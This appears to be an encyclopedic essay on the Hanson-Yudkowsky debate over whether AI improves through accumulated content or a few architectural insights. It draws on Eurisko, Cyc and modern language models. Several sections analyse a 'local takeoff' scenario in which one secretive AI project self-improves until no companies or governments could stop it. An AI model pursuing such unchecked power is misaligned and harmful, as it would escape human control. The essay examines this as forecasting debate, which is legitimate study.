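# Content versus architecture in AI progress: can one project pull far ahead of the rest?

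## What the dispute is about

The dispute over content and architecture in artificial intelligence (AI) is about what makes AI improve, and whether one project could improve fast enough to leave all the others far behind. It goes back to a 2008 exchange between Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who had spent nine years as a computer researcher, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist and co-founder of the non-profit Singularity Institute (later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute). Hanson thought that AI improves mainly by accumulating many pieces of knowledge and skill, work that a whole industry does and shares. Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights into how thinking works could matter more, and that the project that found them would keep most of the benefit.

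### The exchange of 2008 and the debate of 2011

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for, mostly in November and December 2008, with guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts in more than 700 pages. Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, whose engineers make tools that help them make better tools. The company keeps the improvements to itself until its costs are low enough for it to enter and dominate most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this plan had even a tiny chance of working. A few days later he asked why anyone should find the plan more believable if a small team of AI minds carried it out.

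In a post of 18 November 2008, Hanson listed what he and Yudkowsky agreed on: machine intelligence would have almost unprecedented impact and risk, it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and some people should already be working out how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded system would go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%. Neither figure rules out the other outcome, though both men argued firmly. Part of the gap came from their methods. Häggström (2013) observed in *Reading the Hanson-Yudkowsky debate* that Hanson prefers to extend past trends, while Yudkowsky reasons from mechanisms to results that nobody has seen before.

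Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in person on 29 June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. Yudkowsky argued for the motion and Hanson against. As recorded in *Debating Yudkowsky* (Hanson 2011), the motion was that the first movers in an "intelligence explosion" would quickly control a much larger fraction of their new world than the first movers in the farming and industrial revolutions did of theirs. The term comes from the mathematician I. J. Good, who suggested that a machine cleverer than its makers could design a still cleverer machine, and so on.

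Hanson used the beginnings of farming and industry to judge how far one AI project could pull ahead. He argued that Edinburgh gained something from being at the start of the industrial revolution but did not take over the world. Northern Europe came closer, but its regions needed each other as trading partners, and people elsewhere could copy them. He guessed that farming spread about equally through farmers moving into new land and through locals who copied them and intermarried. Only the first humans displaced nearly all their rivals, because other species could neither copy them nor trade with them. Yudkowsky thought the rise of the first humans was the best guide to AI.

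Before the debate, the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40; afterwards, it favoured Hanson by 33 to 32. Hanson gave this result little weight because, he said, contrarians usually win such debates. Twenty fewer people voted the second time, so the swing may be due as much to who voted as to who changed their mind.

The LessWrong Wiki's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* lists a further post by Hanson in 2014 and an exchange in 2017 over the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero. In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) was still objecting to much the same scenario, in which a system finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method and keeps working across a very wide range of tasks and through many orders of magnitude.

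### Local takeoff and sector-wide growth

The debaters called this scenario "foom". A plainer name is local takeoff, meaning a rapid rise in ability that is confined to one project and leaves all others far behind. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces Hanson's sketch of the typical case, in which a small team with one AI system and resources that are tiny on a global scale finds and applies a big innovation in software architecture. At Jane Street, the debaters called this "a brain in a box in a basement".

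The alternative is sector-wide growth, in which many developers improve rapidly because they use one another's advances. Hanson thought the history of economic growth pointed to a possible shift, sometime in the next century, to a world economy growing a hundred or a thousand times faster than today's. But he doubted that this growth would start in one place and stay there.

In the summary of his position that opens the later review *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, Yudkowsky describes a fast takeoff, lasting weeks or hours, not years or decades. But by the end of the 2008 exchange he had made clear that his core argument did not depend on a one-week takeoff and would still hold if it took two years. Hanson replied that if the system became visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of.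 The lead therefore has to be long compared with the time others need to notice it and respond, rather than longer than some fixed number of weeks.

Yudkowsky also complained that Hanson had chosen to argue that AI systems will not leave each other behind, which is easier than arguing that AI systems as a group will not leave humans behind. He was right that the two claims are separate. Rapid growth shared among a hundred developers could still go badly for everyone else, so showing that Hanson is right about locality would not show that AI is safe.

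### Content, architecture and compute

Content is whatever a system has learned or been given that helps it with particular tasks. Architecture is the general design by which it learns and thinks about any subject, which in this dispute includes its learning algorithms. Compute is the number of calculations used to train or run the system.

A cook's recipes, for example, are content, and so are her sense of when the onions are done and her habit of tasting before she adds salt. The architecture is the human brain's general way of learning from experience, which she shares with people who cannot cook. Compute has no exact counterpart here, but the amount of thinking her brain does over years of practice comes close.

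The same distinctions apply to a language model, a program trained to predict the next piece of a text. Its content includes the facts it has learned, its grammar, its ability to spot a bug in a program, and any worked examples a user gives it. Its architecture is the layout of its neural network and the rule that adjusts the network's numbers after each wrong guess. Its compute is the arithmetic that chips perform to train it and to produce each answer.

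In the comments to Hanson's post "Shared AI Wins", Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby gets raw data fed into the right architecture. Hanson replied that a baby gets both, but that its genes also supply a great deal of information about which patterns to expect, and its parents steer its attention towards useful ones. He explained that by information he meant any content within the architecture "that helps you focus attention well", rather than direct facts such as the capital of France. A chess player's eye for a weak pawn counts, as does a doctor's sense of which symptom to ask about next.

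This makes content a broad category, and its boundary with architecture is blurry. In "Wrapping Up", a post of 7 December 2008, Hanson defined content as a system's small modular features and architecture as its most important and least modular ones. Yudkowsky counted as architecture some things that sound like knowledge, such as knowing to look for causes behind what one observes. When the point came up at Jane Street, Hanson granted that Yudkowsky might call much of this content architecture, but said that a million little pieces amount to content whatever they are called. His reply shows that the labels were a way to discuss lumpiness, meaning how much of total progress comes from a few large advances rather than many small ones. The debaters used "architecture" to name the place where large advances might lie.

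Computing power is neither content nor architecture. Yudkowsky pointed out that a laptop runs at about two billion cycles a second and a neuron at about two hundred, so a machine that did what a brain does, but a million times faster, would do a year's thinking in about 31 seconds. Hanson replied in *Debating Yudkowsky* that the advantages of silicon do not count as architectural insights, because all competing teams have them. This is true of the speed of chips but less true of their number, since one project can buy many more than another. Hanson's November 2008 list of what makes competitors unequal starts with differences in resources.

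### What "far ahead" can mean

A project can be far ahead in at least three senses. Its system can solve test problems months before rivals' systems do. The project can hold a dominant share of a market. Or it can be so powerful that no combination of companies and governments could stop it from doing as it liked.

These senses do not imply one another. Hanson's 2008 list also includes the possibilities that demand may be very sensitive to quality, so a slightly better product could take most of the sales, and that users may prefer whatever product others use, regardless of quality. Either can let a firm dominate a market with hardly any lead in ability.

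The original dispute was about the power to overrule everyone. Measuring ability by something like economic output, Hanson estimated that the world is about ten orders of magnitude bigger than one human, and that the AI in Yudkowsky's story begins far below one human. He guessed that to gain that power, the AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, within roughly a week. Yudkowsky did not accept this schedule. He allowed some number of years to bring the system to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement to reach advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Even by his figures, gaining such power is different from having the best test results.

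A short lead in time can still become a large lead in power if progress is fast enough. If one project is six months ahead and ability doubles every year, the leader is about 1.4 times as capable as its rival. If ability doubles every week, the same lead amounts to 26 doublings, a factor of about 67 million. So short leads in the past are evidence against local takeoff only to the extent that progress continues at roughly the same pace.

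### Two chains of claims

Hanson's argument, as he put it in "Wrapping Up", comes down to this:

1. AI systems get better mainly by gaining content.
2. Content passes easily from one project to another.
3. So no project pulls far ahead of the rest.

Hanson's argument assumes that AI developers share content. This assumption is easy to overlook because it is part of the scenario he asked readers to imagine, in which a large community of AI developers with real customers mostly follows common standards and draws on common content. The whole sector might grow very quickly in that scenario, but it is hard to see how one developer would pull far ahead of the others. However, the sharing is an assumption about how an industry behaves, and it does not follow from the importance of content.

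A company can keep its content private, including its records, its training examples and the finished system trained on them. Hanson also held that the rate at which a system gains content depends mostly on how much it already has, much as large cities grow larger because they start out large. This feedback helps every project if content circulates, but if companies keep their content private, it favors whichever has the most, and Hanson's premise about content begins to support Yudkowsky's conclusion.

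Hanson himself described a scenario in which the decisive gain is content and a single group gets it first. He expected that the content of human heads would most likely reach computers through whole-brain emulation, which means scanning a brain and running a working model of it. At Jane Street he conceded that this could give one group a sudden lead. An emulation that is almost right does nothing useful, but a working one has all the content of a human mind. If computing were cheap by then, the first group to succeed could make many copies very fast, though he thought cheap computing at that point was relatively unlikely.

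Design insights can be public. Yudkowsky's example of a deep insight was the Bayes net, a way of representing which things influence which, and anyone could read about it in Judea Pearl's textbook *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Once an insight that deep is published, it helps every project that can use it.

Yudkowsky's argument can take the same form:

1. A few insights into the general design of a mind are very powerful.
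2. Their benefits stay with the project that finds them.
3. They help that project to find the next ones, so its lead keeps growing.

Hanson, a critic of the scenario, gave its fullest step-by-step version in *Debating Yudkowsky*. He supposed that many powerful insights remain undiscovered and that brains must be restructured to use them, so ordinary humans cannot. One team finds such an insight and builds an AI around it. That AI then searches for further insights more efficiently than the combined efforts of all the other teams that share their results. It restructures itself around the next insight and continues until it is extraordinarily good at thinking in general. Only then does it take in the large amount of specific knowledge it lacked, and within weeks it knows more than the rest of the world combined. Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected a powerful AI to contain a great deal of content,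 but they disagreed about whether a good enough design could gather that content quickly on its own.

Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about how many insights the scenario requires. Hanson calculated that twenty insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its ability by about a million, which he thought nowhere near enough. Yudkowsky said at Jane Street that one or two might be enough. He also guessed that researchers still needed about ten insights on the scale of Pearl's to understand intelligence. Hanson acknowledged that if a single insight were powerful enough, the argument would not need the step about finding the next ones.

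For one project to pull far ahead, the benefits of an insight must stay with the project that finds it. Yudkowsky gave several reasons to expect this: nobody can rewrite a human brain to use a better algorithm, AI projects build their systems so differently that an improvement to one may not fit another, and teams keep secrets. The Jane Street audience laughed when he said that his own institute planned to keep its most important insights private and hoped everyone else would publish. If a powerful insight instead reaches rivals before its finder can build much on it, the whole sector grows, even if Yudkowsky is right about the power of insights. During the debate, he asked Hanson to separate the question of whether the potential for such a system exists from the question of whether that potential is centralized.

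## The argument that AI advances by accumulating content

Much of the case for content comes from Douglas Lenat (1950–2023), an American AI researcher. Lenat spent about nine years on programs meant to make discoveries, and decided that they had stalled because they contained too little knowledge. He devoted the rest of his career to writing down common knowledge for a computer. In 2008 Yudkowsky suggested that Eurisko, one of the discovery programs, might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built, and that Lenat had wasted his life on the work that followed. Hanson answered that anyone who admired Eurisko that much should take seriously what Lenat thought he had learned from it.

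### Eurisko and the lesson Lenat drew

Lenat gave his first discovery program, AM (1976), about 100 simple mathematical concepts and a few hundred heuristics, or rules of thumb for finding something worth exploring. *Discovery Systems* (Haase 1987) describes one heuristic that defines a new concept for the overlap when some but not all examples of one concept are also examples of another. AM applied this rule to the ways of splitting numbers into factors. Some splits have exactly two factors, so AM defined the set of such splits, checked which numbers belonged there, and arrived at the primes. Another heuristic led it to add primes together, and from the results it proposed Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes.

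AM could form new concepts but not new heuristics. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, thought this limit finally stopped it, because each new field that AM opened needed its own heuristics. Lenat wrote Eurisko to get around this limit. It stored heuristics in the same form as other concepts, so one heuristic could examine and change another. For example, one of Lenat's heuristics was to try a looser version of any condition that is rarely met. In Eurisko, a heuristic like that could loosen the condition of another heuristic that rarely applied.

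In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat explained why creating new heuristics was harder than creating new concepts. AM had created concepts by making small changes to code in the programming language Lisp. Lisp is close to mathematics, so a small change to the code for one mathematical function often gives another sensible function. Similar changes to the code for a heuristic nearly always gave a useless or harmful rule. Lenat therefore designed a new language that split each heuristic into dozens of separate entries, such as when it might be relevant, what must be true before it applies and what it does. Changing one entry usually produced a rule that still made sense.

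Eurisko's best-known success came in a wargame in which each player spends a trillion imaginary credits on a fleet of spaceships, under more than a hundred pages of rules. Lenat entered 146 concepts about the game by hand. Eurisko then fought simulated battles and adjusted its ratings of weapons and designs. Its rating of energy guns fell, for instance, because ships could carry enough armour to make them harmless. Eurisko's fleet won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before. The organisers changed the rules, and a different Eurisko fleet won in 1982. Lenat went through the results each morning and removed rules he thought were bad, and he put his own share of the credit at 60%. He also tried letting the program alter the code that chose what it worked on next, but that always produced bugs.

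Eventually Eurisko, too, ran out of useful changes to make. In *On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (1987), Lenat and Feigenbaum reported that it had run for several thousand hours of computing time in half a dozen fields. They had expected computing time to be the limit, but it was not. They thought the program probably had enough methods, but it lacked knowledge to apply them to. They compared it to a campfire that dies out because it is too small, and too far from the nearest trees, to start a blaze. A program learns by connecting new information to knowledge it already has, so one with very little knowledge learns very slowly.

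Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, gave an example of how existing knowledge could speed up learning. Suppose a program has matched medicine with warfare, so that bacteria correspond to enemy soldiers and drugs to weapons. Its medical knowledge includes the concept of susceptibility to drugs, but its military knowledge has no counterpart. The program can create one, susceptibility to weapons, and infer that it applies to enemy soldiers because susceptibility to drugs applies to bacteria. A program with only medical knowledge could not take this step.

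Haase offered a different diagnosis from Lenat's, blaming a fault in AM's design. AM got from lists to numbers by replacing every item in a list with the same token, so that a list of five different things became five identical marks. Lenat, reading the output, named these rows of marks "numbers". But the heuristic that produced them could do nothing further with them, and AM used it only once. Haase argued that a discovery program must be able to build on its own results, and he was writing one, Cyrano, on that principle. If he was right, giving AM more facts would not have fixed the fault.

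To decide between these accounts, someone would have had to give the same program vastly more knowledge and see whether it kept going, but nobody did. Eurisko's history also suggests that design mattered more than Lenat later claimed. His new language for heuristics was a change of design, and without it the program could hardly have revised its rules at all.

### How Cyc stores facts and draws conclusions

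In 1984 Lenat started Cyc, a project to write down common sense by hand. Lenat (1995) explained in *CYC* that he saw no other way, because a program has to know a lot before it can learn much by reading. In the sentence "The police arrested the demonstrators because they feared violence," a reader knows that "they" means the police, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", "they" means the demonstrators. A program needs to know something about police and demonstrators to tell the difference. Since it also cannot come to know a lot without reading, Lenat hoped to break the circle by entering about a million statements by hand.

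Lenat and Feigenbaum planned three stages. People would first write a broad store of knowledge. Once it was large enough, the program would learn faster by reading than people could type. When it had caught up with human knowledge, it would learn by running experiments. They estimated that the first stage would need fewer than a million frames (structured entries, each describing one concept), about 200 person-years of work, $50 million and a decade. Lenat (1989) jokingly answered the question in his title, *When Will Machines Learn?*, with the date 1 September 1994.

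Lenat and R. V. Guha, who worked together on Cyc, stated the principle behind it in 1993. They held that content is the bottleneck in achieving AI, that adjusting architecture, implementation and representation gets a researcher only so far, and that "sooner or later, someone has to bite the Content bullet."

Cyc's statements are mostly things too obvious for an encyclopedia: you have to be awake to eat, or half a lump of peanut butter is a lump of peanut butter but half a table is not a table. The program combines them by logical inference. Suppose someone asks whether a surgeon is likely to be a mason, and Cyc contains these three statements:

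1. Surgeons are doctors.
2. Masons are builders.
3. If neither of two professions is a kind of the other, someone in one of them is probably not in the other.

Cyc finds surgeons listed as doctors but not as masons, and masons listed as builders but not as surgeons. The general rule about professions therefore applies, and Cyc concludes that a surgeon is probably not a mason. By Lenat's account, Cyc covered about a thousand occupations, so one general rule and a thousand statements like "surgeons are doctors" saved its staff from entering another million like "surgeons are rarely masons".

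The conclusion holds only by default. Cyc weighs arguments for and against, so a record of a surgeon who also lays bricks would outweigh the general rule against it. Cyc also attaches each statement to a context, because a statement can be true in one context and false in another. For example, you can usually see people's noses but not their hearts, except during heart surgery.

### Hanson's five reasons

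After the Jane Street debate, Hanson gave five reasons in *Debating Yudkowsky* for thinking that powerful insights into the design of minds are rare. One is Lenat's lesson, and the others come from the economics of innovation, the history of growth, the opinions of older AI researchers and the record of successful AI systems.

Hanson concluded from research on innovation that most value comes from many small advances. Broadly useful advances are rarer, he argued, and usually need many small ones to support them. Since intelligence covers practically every mental task, he expected that improving it would take a great many. He had similarly argued, in one of the first posts in Hanson and Yudkowsky's collection, that a useful computer tool needs thousands of small insights from a large community of people who build and use it.

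The evidence is mixed. Samuel Hollander's study of DuPont's rayon plants, *The Sources of Increased Efficiency* (1965), supports Hanson. In most of the plants, minor technical changes together lowered costs more than major ones did. But the payoffs from separate inventions are very unequal. In *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000), F. M. Scherer and Dietmar Harhoff compared eight data sets on inventions and innovations by firms and universities. The most valuable tenth accounted for 48% to 93% of total returns, depending on the data set.

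These findings are compatible, because Hollander followed the improvement of one product while Scherer and Harhoff compared many separate inventions. Hanson's statement is too strong if it means that the typical small invention supplies most of the value. But the top tenth of a large collection still includes many inventions with many owners, and money earned is only a rough measure of how far a technology advanced. Yudkowsky's scenario requires one or a few insights that outweigh everything else in the field, and the ordinary inequality among inventions is much less extreme than that.

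A single piece of content can also produce a large advance. Lenat and Feigenbaum's main example was Dendral, a program that worked out the structure of molecules from laboratory measurements. For one molecule, the limits of three-dimensional space left 42,867,912 possible structures. Three further bodies of chemical knowledge reduced the number to 1,074,648, a factor of 40. Another piece of content, the rules for interpreting nuclear magnetic resonance measurements, then cut it to one, a factor of about a million. Lenat and Feigenbaum also held that each added piece of knowledge helps more than the last until a program is competent at its task. If so, steady accumulation can still produce a sudden rise in performance.

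Hanson argued that the first humans, the first farmers and the first industrial societies each increased how fast the world's capacity to support people grew, without immediately making that capacity much larger. He thought growth sped up each time because innovations began to spread further and faster. If so, any gain from the design of the human brain must have come mainly from helping innovations spread.

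That is a small sample, and population figures for the earliest humans are largely guesswork. Even if Hanson is right, the ability to learn from other brains through language could itself have come from a powerful change in brain design, whose benefits arrived as content. Hanson also said that culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support, and large ones after that. If so, a fairly small change in the brain could have determined whether knowledge accumulated at all. So the history suggests that content produced most of the progress, but it does not show that design insights are weak.

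Hanson reported that older AI researchers tend to see each new architecture as a rearrangement of old ones. They are often right about where ideas come from, but an idea's origins are a poor guide to its importance. The transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, changed the field even though its main parts already existed when researchers at Google introduced it in 2017. One of those parts was attention, a way for a network to weigh which earlier words matter for the present one. The transformer dropped the step-by-step processing of earlier language networks, which made training on very large amounts of text much more practical.

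A commenter named Jed suggested a middle position in the 2008 exchange. He listed insights that he thought went well beyond ordinary engineering, including the measurement of information and the switch from logic to statistical learning. He argued that most of them came from engineers who had worked on related problems for decades until the underlying difficulty became visible. On this view, deep insights are real and powerful, but if they usually arise this way, then as a field accumulates experience, people in several places are likely to find them at about the same time.

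Finally, Hanson pointed to AI's past successes. Most, he wrote, come when hardware becomes cheap enough to run old methods on a larger scale, and the big recent ones came from combining many small contributions. He cited Watson, the IBM system that had just beaten two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and Peter Norvig, Google's director of research, who argued that large amounts of data work better than elegant theories.

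The part about hardware and data has held up well. Neural networks and the standard method of training them were decades old when cheap graphics chips made them practical on a large scale, around 2012. The Watson example has held up less well. Watson's engineers built more than a hundred separate techniques and a way to combine them, whereas a language model is a single network, and training determines how its parts work together. The progress that came from cheap hardware shows that a field can advance a long way without a new theory of thinking, but it isn't evidence for the importance of content as such.

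### What became of Cyc

Lenat's lesson is the one reason that someone tested, since he and his staff acted on it for almost four decades. Liu's *Cyc* (2025) put the totals at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, and found no evidence that the system had reached general intelligence. That is ten times the labour and four times the money that Lenat and Feigenbaum had allowed for the first stage. Rules and frames are different units, so the 30 million rules can't be compared directly with their million frames. But Cyc took far more effort than they expected it to need, and it never reached the point where it would mostly teach itself.

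Cyc did find some uses. In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* described a company called Lucid working with the Cleveland Clinic to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could type a request such as "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window", and the system was supposed to return suitable patients and the reasoning behind each choice. Being able to trace every step is an advantage, but the clinic's staff and Lucid first had to add new medical knowledge and a new interface, as people do when building ordinary expert systems.

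Hanson proposed a test in 2008. If knowing a lot is nearly as important as Lenat believed, he wrote, serious AI projects should want to import Cyc's knowledge, even if they prefer another architecture. The commenter Don Geddis replied that, as far as he knew, no large independent project had ever done so. This remained true in later years. *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025) describes Cyc's reception outside Lenat's company as lukewarm and suggests this may be because Cyc was a closed system. Secrecy probably did some harm, but Lenat's company had released a public portion, OpenCyc, and no major AI project built on that either.

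The most damaging objection to the argument from content is that the largest attempt to supply content directly did not produce a fast learner. Hanson acknowledged in 2011 that this attempt, Cyc, had a great deal of content but still did not learn fast. He suggested that it might not yet have enough content, or that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

The suggestion that Cyc needed more content is hard to refute, because a defender can say the same of any system that fails. It also fits poorly with Lenat's own estimates. The suggestion about format is more plausible, but it weakens the case for content. If the way a system stores knowledge determines whether that knowledge is useful for learning, then design matters more than Guha and Lenat allowed.

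Yudkowsky had argued this point in 2008. He wrote that a trainer can teach a chimpanzee to hold up signs reading "Paris", "Is-Capital-Of" and "France", but nobody can explain to it that Paris is the capital of France, even though its brain is far more sophisticated than Cyc. Another commenter, Marcello, compared Cyc's entries to a dollar bill on an island where nobody has heard of money. Symbols are knowledge only for a system that can do something with them. Hanson replied that computers already do many things that no chimpanzee can learn, so answering encyclopedia questions might be as good a starting point as any. That was a fair reason to try Cyc, but it did not answer the objection that Cyc's entries were only labels.

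Lenat's critics and admirers have mostly disagreed about his method. Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, wholeheartedly agreed that an AI needs a lot of knowledge of the world, and treated the encoding of that knowledge as a separate question. Marcus, in *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, did not expect anyone to use Cyc as it stood, but argued that someone must still get machines to represent and reason about common sense.

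Shortly before his death, Lenat wrote *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (Lenat and Marcus, 2023). The paper complained that language models produce plausible answers which may be wrong, and proposed joining them to a system like Cyc that can show each step of its reasoning. The models had absorbed far more knowledge than Cyc ever held, but Lenat and Marcus thought they lacked a reliable way to reason with it. In 1987, by contrast, Lenat had endorsed the hypothesis that intelligence needs no reasoning method that researchers did not already have. Since 2023, the leading language models have become much better at reasoning without Cyc or anything like it.

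### Two forecasts about raw text

In a 2008 discussion of Cyc, Hanson said that AI systems able to use Cyc should be feasible well before systems able to use "random human writings", because Cyc is more structured and easier to parse. One commenter said he could not take that for granted. Another asked whether Yudkowsky was imagining an AI that would skip Cyc and go straight to Wikipedia, Google Books and the open web. Language models have since put Hanson's claim to the test.

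That is close to what happened. Developers trained language models on web pages, books and computer code, and the models learned to use ordinary writing without Cyc. Hanson had the order wrong for the systems he was talking about, which were new AI systems that would benefit from Cyc's knowledge, although Cyc's own software had used it long before then. Today's models can read logical notation like Cyc's largely because they first learned from ordinary text and code.

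Language models now routinely work out what "they" means in sentences like the one about the police. Lenat had a serious argument that statistics about which words occur together could not settle this, because people rarely write down the most basic facts, which every reader knows. A novelist may never state that people have to be awake to eat, but in thousands of novels people wake up and then have breakfast, and hardly anyone eats while asleep. A network trained to predict such text does better if it picks up this regularity, even though no sentence states it. It can also start from random numbers and improve a little with each error, so it does not need a million facts to begin. This was a way out of Lenat's circle, but he had dismissed it in 1987, when he and Feigenbaum put "If only our neural net were big enough" on a list of things that researchers wrongly wished were true.

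Hanson's other statement, in his post "Shared AI Wins", was more sweeping. He called it "pure fantasy" to think that feeding raw data into the right mathematical design could create human-level intelligence. Taken at face value, this claim has held up poorly. Developers have built systems that match skilled people at many kinds of intellectual work by training a general design on an enormous amount of unannotated text. They also train the models on answers that people have written or rated and on problems with checkable solutions, but most of the models' knowledge of the world came from predicting text that nobody had translated into facts and rules.

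When commenters objected, Hanson clarified that he agreed raw data and the right architecture could eventually produce human-level intelligence. He considered it a fantasy to think this could happen in a reasonable time compared with using what human minds already contain, which he called "our precious heritage". He thought an AI project would have to find a way to inherit big chunks of it.

On that reading he was much closer to the truth. Text is raw in that nobody has sorted it for a machine, but unlike video from a camera pointed at a street, it was written by people who chose what was worth noticing, named it and recorded what they had worked out. OpenAI trained its 2020 language model, GPT-3, on about 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Someone who read eight hours a day for sixty years would get through about 1% of that.

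Hanson misjudged where AI systems would inherit their content from. When the commenter Tim Tyler pointed out that the internet was full of content and mostly open to anyone, Hanson replied that it "doesn't really count as content to creatures that don't know how to parse it". By content he meant something already inside a mind and ready for use. Language models later turned internet text into content of this kind, and they could do so because of a general learning method, which counts as architecture in this dispute.

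Language models refute the claims that people must write an AI's common sense by hand and that knowledge must be supplied in a structured form. Lenat's observation that knowledge makes learning faster still holds. A trained model can often learn a new task from a few examples in a user's message, while an untrained network of the same design cannot. Language models do not refute the claim that AI needs a vast amount of human content, but they cannot prove it either, because their developers gave them that content from the start. Disproving it would require an equally general system that learned without human writings or examples, and nobody has built one.

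## The argument that a few insights into design could decide the matter

Language models acquired common sense through a general method that Lenat had dismissed, so the design of a learner clearly matters. Yudkowsky made the stronger claim that a handful of design discoveries of a particular kind could be worth more than everything else a field had accumulated.

### What Yudkowsky means by an insight

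In his 2008 posts, Yudkowsky used "insight" for a piece of knowledge that makes a whole range of problems easier to solve. His example was calculus. In the 1630s the Italian mathematician Bonaventura Cavalieri worked out the area under the curve y = x², then y = x³, one power at a time, up to the ninth. Calculus gives a single formula, aⁿ⁺¹/(n + 1), for the area under y = xⁿ from 0 to a, so anyone who knows it can handle the hundredth power as quickly as the second.

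Calculus also shows that a powerful insight doesn't always give its finder a lasting lead. Isaac Newton worked out most of it in 1665 and 1666 but published almost nothing. Gottfried Leibniz found it independently about ten years later and published in 1684. Mathematicians on the Continent were soon doing more with it than Newton's followers in Britain.

An insight into the design of minds might differ from one like calculus, which ordinary brains can use, because people could not install it in their own heads. Hanson's step-by-step version of the scenario, in *Debating Yudkowsky*, requires that only a rebuilt mind can use the insight, so that the AI that embodies it can outpace all the rival teams in finding the next one. A commenter on Hanson's post doubted that the insights had to be large, arguing that if the first AI researcher to surpass the best human produced ten or a hundred times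 as many insights a week, its owner could gain a large advantage even if every insight were small.

In the posts that he and Yudkowsky collected, Hanson used the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart as a historical test case. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people build better tools. His team spent years on the idea and in 1968 showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. By the early 1970s he had lost most of his funding and the team had dispersed. Hanson doubted that even a trip to the future to see modern software would have changed the outcome much.

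Yudkowsky asked what distinguished Engelbart from the two occasions when, in his view, something really had taken over the world. He later answered for one of them, the human brain. He thought it mattered how differently the competitors were built and how quickly a competitor's output became part of what produced its next output. Engelbart's team got better tools every year but kept the same brains. Hanson replied that he did not see why AI systems would build on their own gains any more than human teams with tools do.

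### Test scores, errors and the invention of science

At Jane Street, Yudkowsky gave six reasons to think that powerful insights remain undiscovered. One was that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, which suggests that the tests all draw on a single general ability. Hanson answered that the correlation could have other causes, since people with different talents might marry and pass both on to their children, skill at one task might help with another, or brains might differ in some overall chemical resource. He saw little reason to think that people with high scores have a feature of brain design that others lack.

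Later genetic research fits Hanson's reply. Aysu Okbay and colleagues (2022) found nearly 4,000 genetic variants linked to years of schooling in a study of three million people, each with a tiny effect. Schooling is only a rough stand-in for test scores, but nothing in the results looks like a part that some people have and others lack. The results are less informative about the design that all humans share. If some general resource lies behind the scores, its nearest counterpart in a machine is probably compute, which rivals can buy.

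Yudkowsky also pointed to the many specific ways in which human reasoning fails, which a better design might avoid. In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone who tests positive for a disease is to have it, if the disease affects one person in a thousand and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. The correct answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 got it right, and the most common answer was 95%.

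Hanson replied that any mind has to trade accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much such errors hurt people in ordinary choices. He expected cheaper computing to make future minds more reliable, but said that would hardly be a new insight into design. The disease problem gives him some further support. When Leda Cosmides and John Tooby (1996) restated it in whole numbers of people instead of percentages, most of the students they tested solved it. Rewording the question is a change in content, and it produced much of the improvement that Yudkowsky wanted from a better brain.

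Yudkowsky also used the invention of science as an example, because one general method brought progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson thought that people had probably tried similar methods many times before, but that science needed enough people, in close enough contact, to keep it going. Ibn al-Haytham was testing theories of light by experiment in the eleventh century, which suggests that Hanson was right about the earlier attempts. Science counts as an insight in Yudkowsky's sense, and may be the most powerful one on record. But people everywhere could take it up without any change in their brains, so it is evidence that insights are powerful but also that their finders don't keep the benefit.

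Yudkowsky's remaining argument that did not rely on animals was that researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most kinds of intellectual work, concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson replied that this community was small, and that its choice to work on architecture did not show that the work would succeed. He said most AI researchers collected and implemented small insights. He also blamed academic incentives, saying that small changes to large projects are hard to publish, so few academics join the big teams needed to combine a lot of content.

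Researchers' choices about what to work on are poor evidence for either man's view. According to Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), most AI researchers before the 2020s were looking for changes in architecture. The field then made some of its fastest progress by training much larger models on much more data.

### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's best evidence is human evolution. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated perhaps six or seven million years ago, a short time for evolution to redesign a brain. A human brain is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's but has much the same parts in the same arrangement. Yet there are about eight billion humans and at most a few hundred thousand chimpanzees, and chimpanzees survive largely where humans let them. If such a modest change in a brain can have such a large effect, another modest change might put an AI as far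 above us as we are above chimpanzees.

Hanson attributed human dominance to culture. Chimpanzees learn from one another, but he thought they do so too little for knowledge to build up. Humans had language, which made what they learned more precise and easier to pass on, and free hands and wider ranges, which gave them more use for it. On this account, humans did not need a big advantage in design to become dominant.

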